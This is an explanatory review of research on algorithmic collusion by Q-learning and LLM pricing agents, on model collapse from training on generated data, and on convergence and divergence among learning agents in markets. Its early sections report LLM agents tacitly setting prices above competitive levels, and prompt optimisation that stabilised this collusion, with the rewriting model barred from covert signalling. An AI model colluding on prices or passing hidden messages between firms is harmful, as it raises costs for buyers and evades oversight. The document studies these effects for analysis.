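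Fish and co-authors had two agents compete in a market modelled on the one in Calvano and colleagues' experiment. Both agents ran on GPT-4, which is now several generations old. In each period, an agent received its costs, prices and its own results from up to 100 past periods, and its own notes from the previous period. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents could not communicate, and each run lasted 300 periods.

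The researchers compared two prompts that both told the agent to maximise long-run profit. One warned against doing anything that would undermine profitability, while the other encouraged exploration and mentioned that pricing below a competitor can increase sales. Neither mentioned collusion or retaliation. Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level, but prices were much higher with the cautious prompt, sometimes above the monopoly price. According to Garra, the main findings also held for newer models and for agents that differed from each other.

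To find out why, Fish and co-authors rewound finished runs to an earlier point, replaced an agent's notes with text expressing concern about a price war, and let the agent set its price again. It chose a higher price than before, so the notes influence prices. The agents also tended to raise and lower their prices after their rival did. Reward and punishment would produce this pattern, but so would simply copying the rival. It is therefore weaker evidence of punishment than the forced price cut in the Q-learning experiment provided.

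### Training before the market and learning within it

The language models did not change during these runs, so anything the agents learned from the market was in the price history and the notes. Experiments that vary one and keep the other the same can show how much each contributes.

Garra used the same market and prompts but replaced GPT-4 with DeepSeek-V3.1. With the cautious prompt, 76 per cent of runs ended above the competitive price, but only about 5 per cent ended above the monopoly price. With the exploratory prompt, the average price was below the competitive price. The two agents' prices were usually close together whether they were high or low, so their similarity was a poor indicator of the price level. The difference from GPT-4 suggests that a model's training has a considerable effect on the prices it sets.

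Bichler and colleagues kept the setup otherwise fixed and changed what the agents saw. Agents that received full price histories, including the rival's prices, charged about the monopoly price. Hiding the rival's prices roughly halved the excess over the competitive price, and so did replacing the full history with a summary. Doing both reduced it further. Asking the agents for a range of prices with probabilities instead of a single price made no difference by itself. When the researchers combined all these changes and let the agents revise their plans only every 50 periods, 13 per cent of the excess remained.

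The agents' notes changed too. At least 96 per cent discussed the rival's behaviour when agents had full histories and visible rivals, compared with at most 6 per cent when they had summaries and hidden rivals. A model's training therefore does not by itself determine its prices. But each version of the experiment had only five runs, whose results varied widely. Bichler and colleagues also warn that hiding prices does not always make a market more competitive, especially when its agents have different setups.

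*Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026) added a form of retraining, which neither of the earlier experiments involved. Two agents competed in several simulated markets while following the same general instructions, which were blank at first. Another language model then read both agents' complete records, including their private notes and profits, and rewrote the instructions. This happened three times.

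The agents already charged supra-competitive prices before any rewriting. After three rounds, their total profit had not changed significantly. But their prices were steadier, and each firm's profit was closer to its share of the monopoly profit, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). The new instructions advised keeping stable price differences and avoiding ties, and they worked in markets the rewriting model had not seen. Tian also forbade the rewriting model from using the instructions as a secret channel between the firms.

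In this experiment, learning from pooled market results mostly changed how the firms divided the profit and how stable their prices were. The high prices came from the model's earlier training and from what the agents learned during each run. The agents shared a model and instructions from the start, so their similarity is not evidence of convergence.

### Do designers have to coordinate?

In most of these experiments, one research team set up both sellers, whereas real competitors would choose their own software. Carissimo, Falniowski and colleagues (2025) argue in *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* that high prices between Q-learners depend on the sellers being set up together. If each designer chose the settings that earned its own firm the most, they say, prices would be nearly competitive, and much higher prices would require the designers to collude.

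Researchers tested two Q-learners that sold identical products at prices from 0 to 6. Each designer chose a learning rate, a fixed exploration rate and a discount factor, with ten options for each, giving 1,000 possible designs per firm and a million pairs. The researchers simulated every pair 40 times for 40,000 rounds and found exactly one in which neither designer would gain by changing its settings alone. In that pair, both designers chose a learning rate of 0.12, a discount factor of 0.22 and an exploration rate of 0.278, so the programs picked a random price more than a quarter of the time. Prices jumped around and were only slightly above the competitive level on average.

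Calvano and colleagues chose settings that let their programs learn thoroughly, without asking whether a firm would want those settings. This is a serious objection to treating the 85 per cent profit gain as a forecast. They also acknowledge that coordination may be easier between programs of the same type.

The experiment does not show that high prices require an agreement. Designers who chose independently ended up with identical settings, while the pairs that earned the most jointly had very different ones. In those pairs, one program explored a lot and learned fast, and the other learned slowly and earned more. Matching settings are therefore poor evidence of collusion between designers. Firms could also have the same settings because they bought the same pricing software. Carissimo and colleagues point out that platforms supply such software to competing sellers and have a reason to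 design it for their joint benefit.

The result also depends on how designers judge success. In the main experiment, they counted all profits earned during learning, which random prices reduced. A firm that first trains its program in a simulation would avoid this loss in the market. Such training transfers only partly, as the drop to 20 per cent with a new partner showed, but it made later learning much faster.

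*Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (2026) models firms that each independently choose how fast their pricing program learns. Prices in the model may eventually become competitive. A firm with a faster program can undercut a slow rival sooner, but in some markets this also makes the rival's program learn to cut its price sooner, which ends the profitable period for both. The paper proves that in these markets, for a range of profits and starting conditions, both firms do best by choosing a moderate learning speed. Prices can then stay high for a long time without coordination between designers. In other markets, a faster program slows the rival's learning, so each firm always wants to be faster and the model has no equilibrium.

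The objection is weaker for sellers that estimate demand from their own records, because ordinary regression alone can lead them to high prices. It is still unresolved for language models. In Fish and co-authors' main experiment, both agents in a run had the same prompt, but a firm choosing its own prompt might do better with one that encourages undercutting.

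## Models trained on their own and one another's outputs

A language model trained on text from the internet may learn partly from what earlier language models wrote, whereas a pricing program learns from what buyers did. Over many generations, training on model-written text can lead to model collapse, in which models' outputs become less varied and less accurate.

Variety can disappear when each model produces a narrower range of outputs than the real data contain, or when different models become more alike. The same training arrangement can prevent one of these losses and cause the other.

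*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) drew wide attention to the narrowing of individual models. A model first loses rare cases (early collapse), and later its outputs vary much less and bear little resemblance to the original data (late collapse). The main cause is sampling. A phrase that makes up 1 in 200 of a model's outputs has a 61 per cent chance of not appearing in a sample of 100. A successor trained only on that sample may never produce the phrase, and then no later model can recover it.

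Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model from Meta. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well. The first model scored 34. Without any of the original text, later generations scored 20 to 28 points worse, but when each generation also received a random 10 per cent of the original text, the damage was minor. Later models produced less varied text, with more of what the first model rated as likely, but they also made new errors that the first model would never have produced.

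### Refitting a bell curve

The two losses are easy to calculate in a very simple case. Suppose real data follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with a variance of 1, and a model consists of just a mean and a variance. The developer fits the model by maximum likelihood, which means using the sample's average as the mean and the average squared distance from it as the variance. The first model learns from 100 real draws. It then generates 100 draws, the second model learns from those alone, and the process continues for 100 rounds.

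Each fit slightly underestimates the variance on average, because the sample's own average is closer to the draws than the true mean is. With 100 draws, the expected estimate is 99 per cent of the source's variance. After 100 rounds,

expected variance within a model = 0.99^100 ≈ 0.37

The mean drifts as well. The average of 100 draws misses the source's mean by a random amount, with a variance equal to the source's variance divided by 100. These misses add up over the rounds:

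variance of the mean = (1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … + 0.99^99) / 100 = 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

If many developers run separate lines of models in this way, the variance between the lines' final means is 0.63. This and the expected variance within a final model add up to 1, so the variety that models lose internally reappears as differences between lines. Turgeman and Tirer (2026), in *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes*, prove the same balance for models that keep all earlier data: the expected fitted variance equals the true variance minus the variance of the fitted mean.

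These differences contain no useful information. Every line started from the same real distribution, so a line whose mean has drifted by 0.8 is wrong.

The average of 0.37 overstates the variance in a typical line. In about half of all lines, the variance falls below 0.13, and a minority of lines with much larger variances pull the average up. Dividing by 99 instead of 100 corrects the underestimate and keeps the expected variance at 1. Shumailov and colleagues prove their Gaussian theorem for estimates like this, which are right on average. The variance in any given line still goes to zero with probability 1, and the expected squared distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

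### Keeping the real data

In this example, each round's output replaces all earlier data. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2024) compares replacement with accumulation, in which developers keep the original data and add each generation's output. In the paper's linear models, test error grew steadily with replacement but stayed below a fixed limit with accumulation.

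The bell curve shows why. With accumulation, the second model learns from 200 draws, the third from 300, and so on. In round k, the new batch is only 1/k of the data, so it moves the mean only 1/k as far as it would by itself, and the variance of that movement is 1/k² as large. Therefore

variance of the mean ≤ (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + …) / 100 = (π²/6) / 100 ≈ 0.016

The balance above gives an expected variance within a model that stays at about 0.98. Accumulation therefore prevents most of the narrowing and most of the drift between lines, even though real draws are only 1 per cent of the data by round 100. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same π²/6 limit for a broad class of statistical models.

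Accumulation is also closer to what developers do. Vu, Reeves and Wenger (2026), in *What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?*, reviewed the published training details of the Llama, GPT and Phi models. They found that developers reuse some old data and add new web content, although most reports since 2023 leave out such details.

Later work has qualified the good news:

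- Computing budgets limit how much data a developer can use. Kazdan, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, let data accumulate but trained each generation on a sample of fixed size. Performance got worse, though slowly.
- Barzilai and Shamir (2025), in *When Models Don't Collapse*, prove that accumulation protects well-behaved models, but also construct models that collapse severely despite it.
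- Zhu, Cheng and colleagues, in *How to Synthesize Text Data without Model Collapse?*, trained language models from scratch on different mixtures and found that a larger share of generated text went with worse performance.
- Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training*, prove that errors grow exponentially in their setting without enough real data. They propose having models check their own output when real data are scarce.

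Some of the disagreement is about what "collapse" means. Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) point out in *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* that researchers can look at the same results and disagree about whether collapse has occurred. For example, the error of the accumulating bell curve never exceeds a small limit, so by one common definition it has not collapsed. Wu, Zhou and Su (2026), in *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, compare a model with one trained on the same amount of real data, and call it collapse if the ratio of their errors grows without limit. By round 100 the accumulated data contain 10,000 draws. If all of them were real, the variance of the mean would be 0.0001. The actual variance is about 160 times as high, and the ratio keeps growing, so by this definition the bell curve has collapsed.

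Turgeman and Tirer (November 2026) study developers who keep collecting new real data but cannot tell it apart from generated data. The fitted curve eventually converges to the true one with any fixed share of real data, however small, and even if that share falls towards zero slowly enough. But the speed depends heavily on the mixture. When less than half of each new batch is generated, halving the squared error of the mean takes twice as much data, the same as with real data alone. At 90 per cent generated data it takes 32 times as much, and at 99 per cent about 10^15 times as much.

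The bleak results of 2024 thus depended largely on throwing real data away. But a guarantee that requires 10^15 times as much data has little practical use, so developers still have good reason to find out which of their data are real.

### Ten models with one pool

In the next case, ten bell-curve models learn from one another. In each round they pool their outputs, which again replace all earlier data, and each successor learns from its own 100 random draws from the pool.

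Let T be the variance of the pool. Each new model has an expected variance of 0.99T, as before. The ten new means also differ slightly, and those differences add to the variance of the next pool. Each mean has a variance of T/100 around the pool's mean. The expected spread of ten such means around their own average is nine tenths of that, or 0.009T. The next pool's expected variance is therefore

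0.99T + 0.009T = 0.999T

After 100 rounds, the pool keeps 0.999^100, or about 0.90, of its original variance. Differences between the models no longer build up, because all the models start each round from the same pool and differ only by that round's sampling error.

| After 100 rounds | Ten separate lines | Ten models with one pool |
|---|---|---|
| Variance within each model | 0.37 | 0.90 |
| Variance between the models' means | 0.63 | 0.009 |
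| Variance of all ten models' output combined | 0.94 | 0.90 |

Training models on a pool of one another's outputs preserves variety within each model but makes the models more alike. The combined output of models trained separately, each on its own outputs, is slightly more varied than that of the pooled models because the separate models drift in different directions.

Pooling also makes each model more accurate. The squared error of its mean is about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.63 for a separate line. But the ten pooled models share more than nine tenths of that error, so averaging them reduces it very little. Averaging the means of ten separate lines gives a lower squared error, about 0.06. For estimating the mean, then, pooling is better for a user of one model but worse for a user who can average all ten.

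### Models with different real data

The ten models all had the same distribution to learn, but when developers have different sources of real data, training on pooled output can reduce the differences between their models. Suppose that one model's real data average 40 and another's average 60, and that each trains half on its own real data and half on the pooled output of both. The pool averages 50, so the models settle at 45 and 55. The difference between them has halved, and the variance has fallen to a quarter of its original value.

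Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, analyse this for any network of models. If exchange is symmetric and each model can reproduce its training mixture accurately, then

variance between models' outputs ≤ variance between their real data / (1 + λμ₂)²

Here λ is the amount of generated data relative to real data, and μ₂ measures how well connected the network is. μ₂ is 0 if the network splits into groups that exchange no data, and 1 if every model draws equally on the output of all models, including its own. In the example both are 1, so the limit is a quarter. With nine parts generated data to one part real, the limit falls to a hundredth.

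Wei and colleagues also tested four image generators of different designs on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. One model's real data covered every category. Of the other three, one had only cats and deer, one had only dogs and frogs, and one had only horses, ships and trucks. In each round, every model generated 10,000 images and trained on a mixture of real and generated ones. More generated data and denser exchange between models generally made them more alike. Models that retrained only on their own output stayed different, but Wei and colleagues attribute this to unstable training, much like the drift between separate bell curves. A high diversity score can therefore mean that the models have specialised or that they are failing in different ways.

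Vu and colleagues ran a similar test on language models. They gave science questions to one copy of a small Llama model, grade-school mathematics problems to another, and the same set of books to both. Over 15 generations, each model trained on its initial data, on the two models' pooled output, or on half of each. The table shows how similar the models' outputs were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum.

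| Outputs compared on | At the start | No generated data | Half generated | All generated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Mathematics problems | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.94 |
| Shared books | 0.50 | 0.59 | 0.64 | 0.58 |

When the models trained on each other's outputs, they became more alike on everything. Without this exchange, they became more alike on the books they shared but less alike on their own specialities. With exchange, each model also improved on the other's subject. When half the data were generated, the science model's loss on mathematics fell from 2.0 to 1.4 and the mathematics model's loss on science fell from 3.7 to 3.0, while each stayed almost as good at its own subject. Both got worse at the other's subject when there was no exchange.

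Some of this agreement is expected when two models both improve, but accuracy does not explain all of it. When all training data were model-generated, the mathematics model's loss on mathematics rose from 1.2 to 1.9, while the science model's fell from 2.0 to 1.8. The two models ended up about equally mediocre at mathematics and more alike than under any other arrangement.

### One bad source can be enough

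Learning from one another's outputs does not protect a group of models from collapse if the group has no stable source. Wu and colleagues draw an arrow from each model or data source to every model that learns from it. Real data and models that are never updated count as stable sources. Any other model is unstable if no chain of arrows leads to it from a stable source. Under their assumptions, a model collapses if it is unstable or if any chain leads to it from an unstable model.

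Suppose three models train only on one another's outputs, and a fourth trains on real data plus the output of one of the three. All four collapse, even if most of the fourth model's data are real, because the errors of the first three grow without limit and any fixed share of their output is eventually enough to ruin the fourth. This result applies after endless rounds of training, and a large share of real data would still keep the damage small for some time. But one developer's real data may not protect its model if other developers train theirs without any.

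Exchange can even speed up collapse when models do different jobs. *Convergence Dynamics and Stabilization Strategies of Co-Evolving Generative Models* (Gao and Li, 2025) analyses a text model and an image model that train on each other. As the image model's outputs narrow, its feedback favours fewer texts, so the text model narrows faster too. Images for rare texts then lose variety fastest. In the pool of bell curves, by contrast, each model supplied more samples of the same thing. The number of models also matters. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (Hodel and West, 2025) found that dividing a fixed amount of data among several language models slowed their collective decline over ten rounds.

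### Buyers supply the answers

The pricing program chooses the price in each sales record, and buyers determine the number of units sold. In the regression models of Wu and colleagues and of Vu and colleagues, by contrast, the inputs come from outside and the previous model generates the answers.

This difference removes the main cause of model collapse. If a program predicts that it will sell 12 units at a price of 5 and buyers take only 8, the next round of data will correct the prediction. A program that charges 5 for a hundred weeks estimates its sales at that price more and more precisely, at least while its rivals and customers stay the same.

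What can disappear is variation in the prices. Suppose that weekly sales vary randomly with a standard deviation of 1, and that a firm has 100 weeks of records. The typical error in its estimate of the slope of demand is

1 / (√100 × standard deviation of its prices)

If the firm's prices have a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in its estimated slope is 0.2, which is small compared with a true slope of −2. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the error is 2, as large as the slope. In both cases the firm knows its average sales to within about 0.1. Wu and colleagues assume that inputs always vary enough to fit the model, but a pricing program can violate that assumption by varying its prices too little.

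Sampling takes 100 rounds to remove 63 per cent of the bell curve's expected variance, but a program that always charges the price with the highest predicted profit can stop varying its price in a single round. This loss of variation is harmless if the chosen price is right and demand never changes.

Pooling involves a similar trade-off. For example, ten shops in ten similar towns, with no rivals, might each sell 18 − 2 × price. If each shop has always charged a single price, different from the others', none can estimate the slope from its own records. By pooling their records, they can estimate it, and all ten move to the most profitable price, 4.5. The pooled data were useful because the shops' prices differed, and acting on those data removes the differences.

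Now suppose customers become less sensitive to price, so that each shop sells 13.5 − price. At a price of 4.5, each shop still sells 9 units. A price of 6.75 would raise profit from 40.5 to about 45.6, but a shop would have to try other prices to discover this, because nothing in the new records shows it.

### Where the analogy fails

The standard remedy for model collapse is to keep the original data, which works because the real distribution stays the same. In the ten towns, keeping the old records would preserve the old slope of −2, which is now wrong, and the shops would have even less reason to doubt their price.

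Real data are not enough to keep a model accurate, even in a market where demand never changes. The two sellers that explored around a price of 3 and ended near the monopoly price kept all their records, and every sales figure came from real buyers. Each seller therefore had what Wu and colleagues call a direct link to a stable source. But Wu and colleagues' theorem assumes that real data show the relationship the model is trying to learn, and these sellers' records left out the rival's price.

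The analogy is much closer when a business fills gaps in its records with its own predictions. A shop that sells out on Tuesday does not observe how many more units it could have sold. If its program inserts a forecast and later trains on that number, the program is learning from its own output. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) tests this kind of learning outside markets, using riboflavin data. As predicted values repeatedly replaced measured ones, the method selected variables increasingly different from those it selected with real measurements, and prediction errors grew.

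The parallel is closest when sellers copy prices without looking at sales or profits. Suppose ten sellers each set next week's price by averaging a random sample of the ten current prices. Their prices soon become nearly identical, like the ten bell curves with one pool. Unlike the bell curves, the prices gain no new variation, so they settle somewhere between the lowest and highest starting prices. The final price depends on those starting prices and on chance, because the sellers ignore buyers' responses.

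## Markets that reward agreement and markets that reward difference

Sellers that average one another's prices become alike whatever buyers do. When sellers respond to profit instead, their similarity depends on how one seller's action changes the best action for the others. In the two-firm market, A's best reply to B's price r is (12 + r) / 4, so a higher price from B makes a higher price more profitable for A. Economists call such actions strategic complements. Among the four producers who chose how much to make, when one made more, it became more profitable for the others to make less, which makes their actions strategic substitutes.

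Shared records can therefore make agents act more alike in one market and less alike in another. If a public report shows that B has done more of something, A has a reason to do more of it when their actions are complements and less of it when they are substitutes.

### Gaps and shared mistakes

Suppose that two agents each move halfway to their best reply every week, and let b be the change in one agent's best reply when the other's action rises by 1. Half of the old gap between the agents remains. The gap between their best replies, which is −b times the old gap because each responds to the other, replaces the other half. So every week

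new gap = (1 − b) / 2 × old gap

and, by a similar calculation,

new distance of their average from equilibrium = (1 + b) / 2 × old distance

| Market | b | Gap multiplied by | Average's distance multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two firms setting prices | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.625 |
| Two producers choosing output | −0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Very strong complements | 1.5 | −0.25 | 1.25 |
| Very strong substitutes | −1.5 | 1.25 | −0.25 |

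With complements, the agents agree with each other before their average reaches equilibrium. With substitutes, the order is reversed. Retraining settles only if both the agents' disagreement and their average's distance from equilibrium shrink. In the third row, the agents move away from equilibrium together. In the last row, they grow further apart while their average stays close to equilibrium.

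Agents can end up alike even with substitutes. The two producers in the second row, for example, both end up making 33.3 units. Lasting differences need a stronger effect, such as unit costs that fall quickly as a producer grows. A producer that starts slightly larger then has lower costs and expands, which makes it worthwhile for the other to shrink. If the two start with exactly the same output, they stay alike because there is no gap to widen.

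### Forecasts that nearly come true

Heemeijer, Hommes and colleagues (2004), in *Forming Price Expectations in Positive and Negative Feedback Systems*, describe an experiment that reversed the direction of the feedback and kept the rest of the market the same. They divided 78 people, mostly students, into 13 markets of six. Each person predicted the next price for 50 periods and earned more for being closer. Everyone in a market saw the same past prices, along with their own past forecasts but nobody else's. Apart from a little random noise, the forecasts determined the price:

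positive feedback: price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

negative feedback: price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

The positive-feedback market resembles a market for shares, where people who expect a high price buy, which pushes the price up. The negative-feedback market resembles a market for crops, where farmers who expect a high price plant more, which brings the price down. In both markets, the equilibrium or "fundamental" price is 60, because if everyone forecasts 60, the price is 60.

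Suppose the average forecast is 50. With positive feedback the price is 50.5, so people who forecast 50 are off by only 0.5 and earn nearly the full reward. With negative feedback the price is 69.5, and they earn nothing.

Heemeijer and colleagues describe "fast coordination" but "slow convergence" with positive feedback, and the reverse with negative feedback. With positive feedback, forecasts were usually close together after a single period, but prices swung slowly around 60, and in two of the seven markets prices seemed to stay above 60. With negative feedback, forecasts took longer to agree, but in most markets prices settled near 60 before the tenth period. In every market, the forecasts of at least four of the six people were within 5 per cent of the actual price by period 4 with positive feedback and by period 8 with negative feedback.

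A simple rule explains part of this. If everyone moves their forecast halfway to the last price, the gaps between forecasts halve every period in both kinds of market, but the average forecast's distance from 60 shrinks by only 2 per cent a period with positive feedback and by 98 per cent with negative feedback. The rule does not explain why people agreed sooner with positive feedback. They probably did so because using the last price as their forecast worked well from the start, whereas with negative feedback it failed at once and people had to look for another method.

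The researchers split the forecasting error into the error of each group's average forecast, which its members shared, and the spread of individual forecasts around that average. After the opening periods, the shared part made up more than 60 per cent of the total squared error on average in both kinds of market, and almost 80 per cent with negative feedback. They interpret this as a sign that people used similar forecasting rules. But six people who all correctly forecast 60 would also share their entire error, because the only error left would be the random noise in the price. The positive-feedback markets are better evidence of excess agreement, since people there agreed on prices well away from 60.

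Bao, Hommes and colleagues (2012) added large, unexpected changes in the fundamental price in *Individual expectations, limited rationality and aggregate outcomes*. They describe negative feedback as strategic substitutes and positive feedback as strategic complements. Prices quickly reached the new level with negative feedback, but with positive feedback they moved too little at first and too far later.

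Language models produced a similar contrast. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, gave the task to groups of six agents running on late-2023 versions of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. With negative feedback, GPT-4 agents reached the equilibrium price in 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 agents in about 25. With positive feedback, GPT-4 agents soon settled at a price slightly above 60, while GPT-3.5 agents went through long booms and slumps. Agents running on the same model used more similar forecasting rules than people did. GPT-4 agents failed to converge in either market when they could see their reasoning from only one previous period, although they still had the full price history.

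### A rule that defeats itself

Forecasters in a market with negative feedback can all be right at once. In other situations, agents do well only if they act differently from one another. The best-known example is the economist Brian Arthur's El Farol problem, named after a bar in Santa Fe. Suppose 100 people decide separately each week whether to go, and the evening is pleasant only if fewer than 60 do. Everyone knows the past attendance. Any forecast that leads everyone to the same decision will be wrong. If they all forecast 40, they all go and the bar is packed, and if they all forecast 80, nobody goes.

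The people in Arthur's model therefore use different prediction rules. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (2026) explains that when attendance is low, more of these rules lead people to go, which raises attendance again. People can also settle into fixed roles. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) cites work by Whitehead in which reinforcement learning sorts the population into regular visitors and people who stay away.

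Challet and Zhang turned the problem into the minority game. An odd number of players each choose one of two sides, and those on the less crowded side win. Everyone sees which side won in each of the last m rounds. In the standard version, each player has two tables, each listing a choice for every possible history of m results, and uses the table that would have done better so far.

With 101 players, at most 50 can win. If everyone flips a coin, about 46 or 47 win on average. If everyone uses the same table, they all make the same choice and nobody wins.

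How well the players do depends mainly on the number of possible histories divided by the number of players, or 2^m / N. If this ratio is small, there are few distinct ways of responding to the public record, so many players have the same or similar tables and switch sides together, which is called the crowded regime. If the ratio is larger, players are less likely to share a table, and they coordinate better than coin-flippers would. *Self-organization, resources and strategies in a minority game* puts the boundary at about 0.34, where coordination is best, and reports that players do worse than coin-flippers below about 0.2. With 101 players, a record of three rounds gives a ratio of 0.08, well within the crowded regime, and a record of five rounds gives 0.32, close to the best value. With much longer records, results return to those of coin-flipping.

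The public record of outcomes can look patternless even when the players are herding, so an analyst who finds no pattern cannot conclude that they are coordinating well. According to the review *Minority Games* (2008), past winners help to predict the next winner in the coordinated regime but not in the crowded one, where the players herd.

Challet and Marsili reported that in the crowded regime, replacing the record with random strings shown to every player made no difference. *Memory is relevant in the symmetric phase of the minority game* later found that the real history does matter when the ratio is below about 0.2. Between 0.2 and 0.34, therefore, players get the same results from a random signal as from the real history, as long as they all see the same signal.

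*Neural Networks, Game Theory and Time Series Generation* describes studies in which players began with widely varying scores for their two tables. Fewer of them then switched at the same time, and coordination in the crowded regime improved. In this game, learning that erased the effect of the starting scores would remove that benefit.

### Users who sort themselves

Agents can also diverge when neither gains by being different. Ginart et al. and Dean et al. study services that retrain only on data from the users who choose them. Each service's decisions affect who chooses it, and therefore what it learns.

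For example, suppose users' tastes are spread evenly from 0 to 10, and two recommendation services, A and B, each offer one kind of content. Users pick the service closer to their taste, and each service then moves to the average taste of its own users. If A starts at 4 and B at 5, everyone below 4.5 chooses A, so A moves to 2.25 and B to 7.25. Further rounds bring them to 2.5 and 7.5. The gap has grown from 1 to 5, although each service only fitted its own data.

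If the services pooled their data, both would move to 5. Users are better off with the split, which reduces the average squared distance between a user's taste and the content from 8.3 to 2.1. The services end up less far apart when users choose less carefully. If a fifth of users pick a service at random, the services settle at 3 and 7. If both services start at exactly 5, users have no reason to prefer either one, so the two sets of users differ only by chance.

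Traders can separate in a similar way. *Emergence of Cooperative Long-Term Market Loyalty in Double Auction Markets* (Alorić, Sollich and colleagues, 2016) simulates 200 identical traders that repeatedly choose whether to buy or sell and which of two markets to use. One market sets prices to favour buyers and the other to favour sellers. Every trader starts with no preference and learns only from its own returns.

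The outcome depends on how strongly traders favour the options that have paid well. At one setting, a trader is 2.8 times as likely to choose an option that scores 0.3 higher than another, and the population stays in one broad group. At a higher setting, the ratio is 8.5 and the population splits into four groups, with one group of buyers and one of sellers loyal to each market. The split raises returns for individual traders and for the population as a whole. It lasts because some traders accept a worse price in exchange for a better chance of trading. For example, buyers in the market that favours sellers earn little per trade, but there are so many sellers that a buyer with a valid offer always finds a partner.

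*Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using reinforcement learning* (Nicole and Sollich, 2018) shows that such a split can be an equilibrium rather than a failure to learn. In its simpler version of the model, traders choose only a market, and the split can be an equilibrium even when they know all the average returns. Returns depend on the ratio of buyers to sellers in each market, and that ratio can be the same whether every trader visits both markets equally often or half always go to one and half to the other. The learning process, not the theory, determines which of these happens. One reason for the split is that traders never see what they would have earned in the market they skipped, so a preference that began by chance can persist.

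Agents that share a policy can still behave differently if they differ in other ways. In *Emergence from Emergence*, Hashimoto, Takata and colleagues (2025) trained a single neural network to trade on behalf of many simulated investors. The network's inputs included each investor's patience, quality of information and attitude to risk. It learned to trade differently for investors with different traits, and removing or scrambling these differences lowered the investors' combined welfare.

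### Language models that try to differ

In November 2025, Ballestero and colleagues ran their naming experiment with 16 language models and 301 people. The experiment shows how agents behave when they know they should differ but have no history to separate them. The table gives the percentage of pairs that chose the same answer, this time including pairs of different models.

| Pairs | No reward for either | Matching rewarded | Differing rewarded |
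|---|---|---|---|
| Two people | 14 | 31 | 4 |
| Two copies of one model | 58 | 72 | 27 |
| Two models, drawn from all pairs | 36 | 52 | 8 |

The models' written reasoning was usually sensible. When the market rewarded difference, they mostly discussed choosing something obscure. But if two copies of a model start with the same idea of what is obscure, both may avoid Paris and choose the same small town.

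Agents that could choose evenly at random would avoid this problem. Two such agents choosing letters of the alphabet would match only 1 time in 26, or about 4 per cent. Language models are poor at making random choices, but that only partly explains the agreement. When the researchers told the models to list up to 100 valid answers and then pick one at random, agreement between copies fell to 12 per cent. The models were therefore already able to do much better than 27 per cent, but they didn't use this method effectively when told only that differing would be rewarded.

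The remaining 12 per cent reflects both imperfect randomness and the copies' similarity. With the same list-and-pick instructions, different models agreed only 3 per cent of the time. They were no better at choosing randomly, but they favoured different answers. Raising the models' temperature, a setting that makes their output more random, also reduced agreement between copies, though they still matched more often than people did. Telling a model it was facing an exact copy of itself lowered agreement by only 2 percentage points.

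The models also differed widely around the 27 per cent average. The ten that reason step by step before answering averaged about 17 per cent, and the other six about 44 per cent. Every model in the first group did better than every model in the second. All 16 are now old, so their exact scores are a poor guide to current models.

Agents in a repeated game can learn from its results. In *Crowded at the Frontier*, Chong, Khor and Ismady (2026) had language models play the minority game in mixed groups. Their theory explains why a better model can lose its advantage as more players use it, much as a trading strategy can stop being profitable when too many traders adopt it. Suppose there are 100 players. Those with the weaker model choose side A 60 per cent of the time, and those with the better model notice this and choose B 80 per cent of the time. If 20 players have the better model, about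 48 players choose B, which wins as the minority side. If 30 have it, about 52 choose B, which loses. Players with the better model now lose more often than the others, although they are still right that the others favour A.

In a small trial with 11 players, a single agent running on Gemini 3.1 Pro had a slight advantage over agents running on the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. Two or three Pro agents had no advantage, and six did worse than the other players. Giving each agent a private random number did not restore the advantage, and few choices in the logs followed the number. The trial fits the theory, but its results were noisy. The evidence that Pro had detected the crowd's habits was weak, and any shared rule might have made the six agents lose.

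### When a crowded market pushes back

A market can also separate agents that don't diverge on their own. In *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026), 50 language-model agents each hire one of 20 trucking companies every day for 30 days. Each agent ranks three companies, and the first with enough room takes the load. Companies raise their prices when demand exceeds their capacity, and they receive customer ratings only for loads they carry. The models are never retrained, but each agent receives current prices, ratings and the results of its last five shipments.

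Most agents wanted the same few companies from the first day, when the three most popular received 79 per cent of first choices on average. The market had not yet produced results to learn from, so this agreement came from the models' similar judgement of the same list. When the list of companies was held fixed, agents running on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all had the same favourite.

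The top three's share then fell to 42 per cent, still well above the 18 per cent that random choices would have produced over the same period. In one run, the favourite's price hit the maximum within 13 days, and its share of first choices dropped from 74 to about 12 per cent. This happened mainly because full companies had to turn loads away, and those loads went to other companies. Rising prices mattered less. When Ezaki and colleagues made prices respond five times more slowly, the favourite's share took longer to fall but still reached about the same level.

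The capacity limits also had the effect of exploration, giving agents information they had not set out to collect. One company had a true reliability of 90 per cent but a displayed rating of only 25 per cent, based on four early reviews. It carried 81 loads and ended the month with a rating of 84 per cent. However, the limits also raised the average price paid from 0.53 to 0.96 and halved the shippers' surplus.

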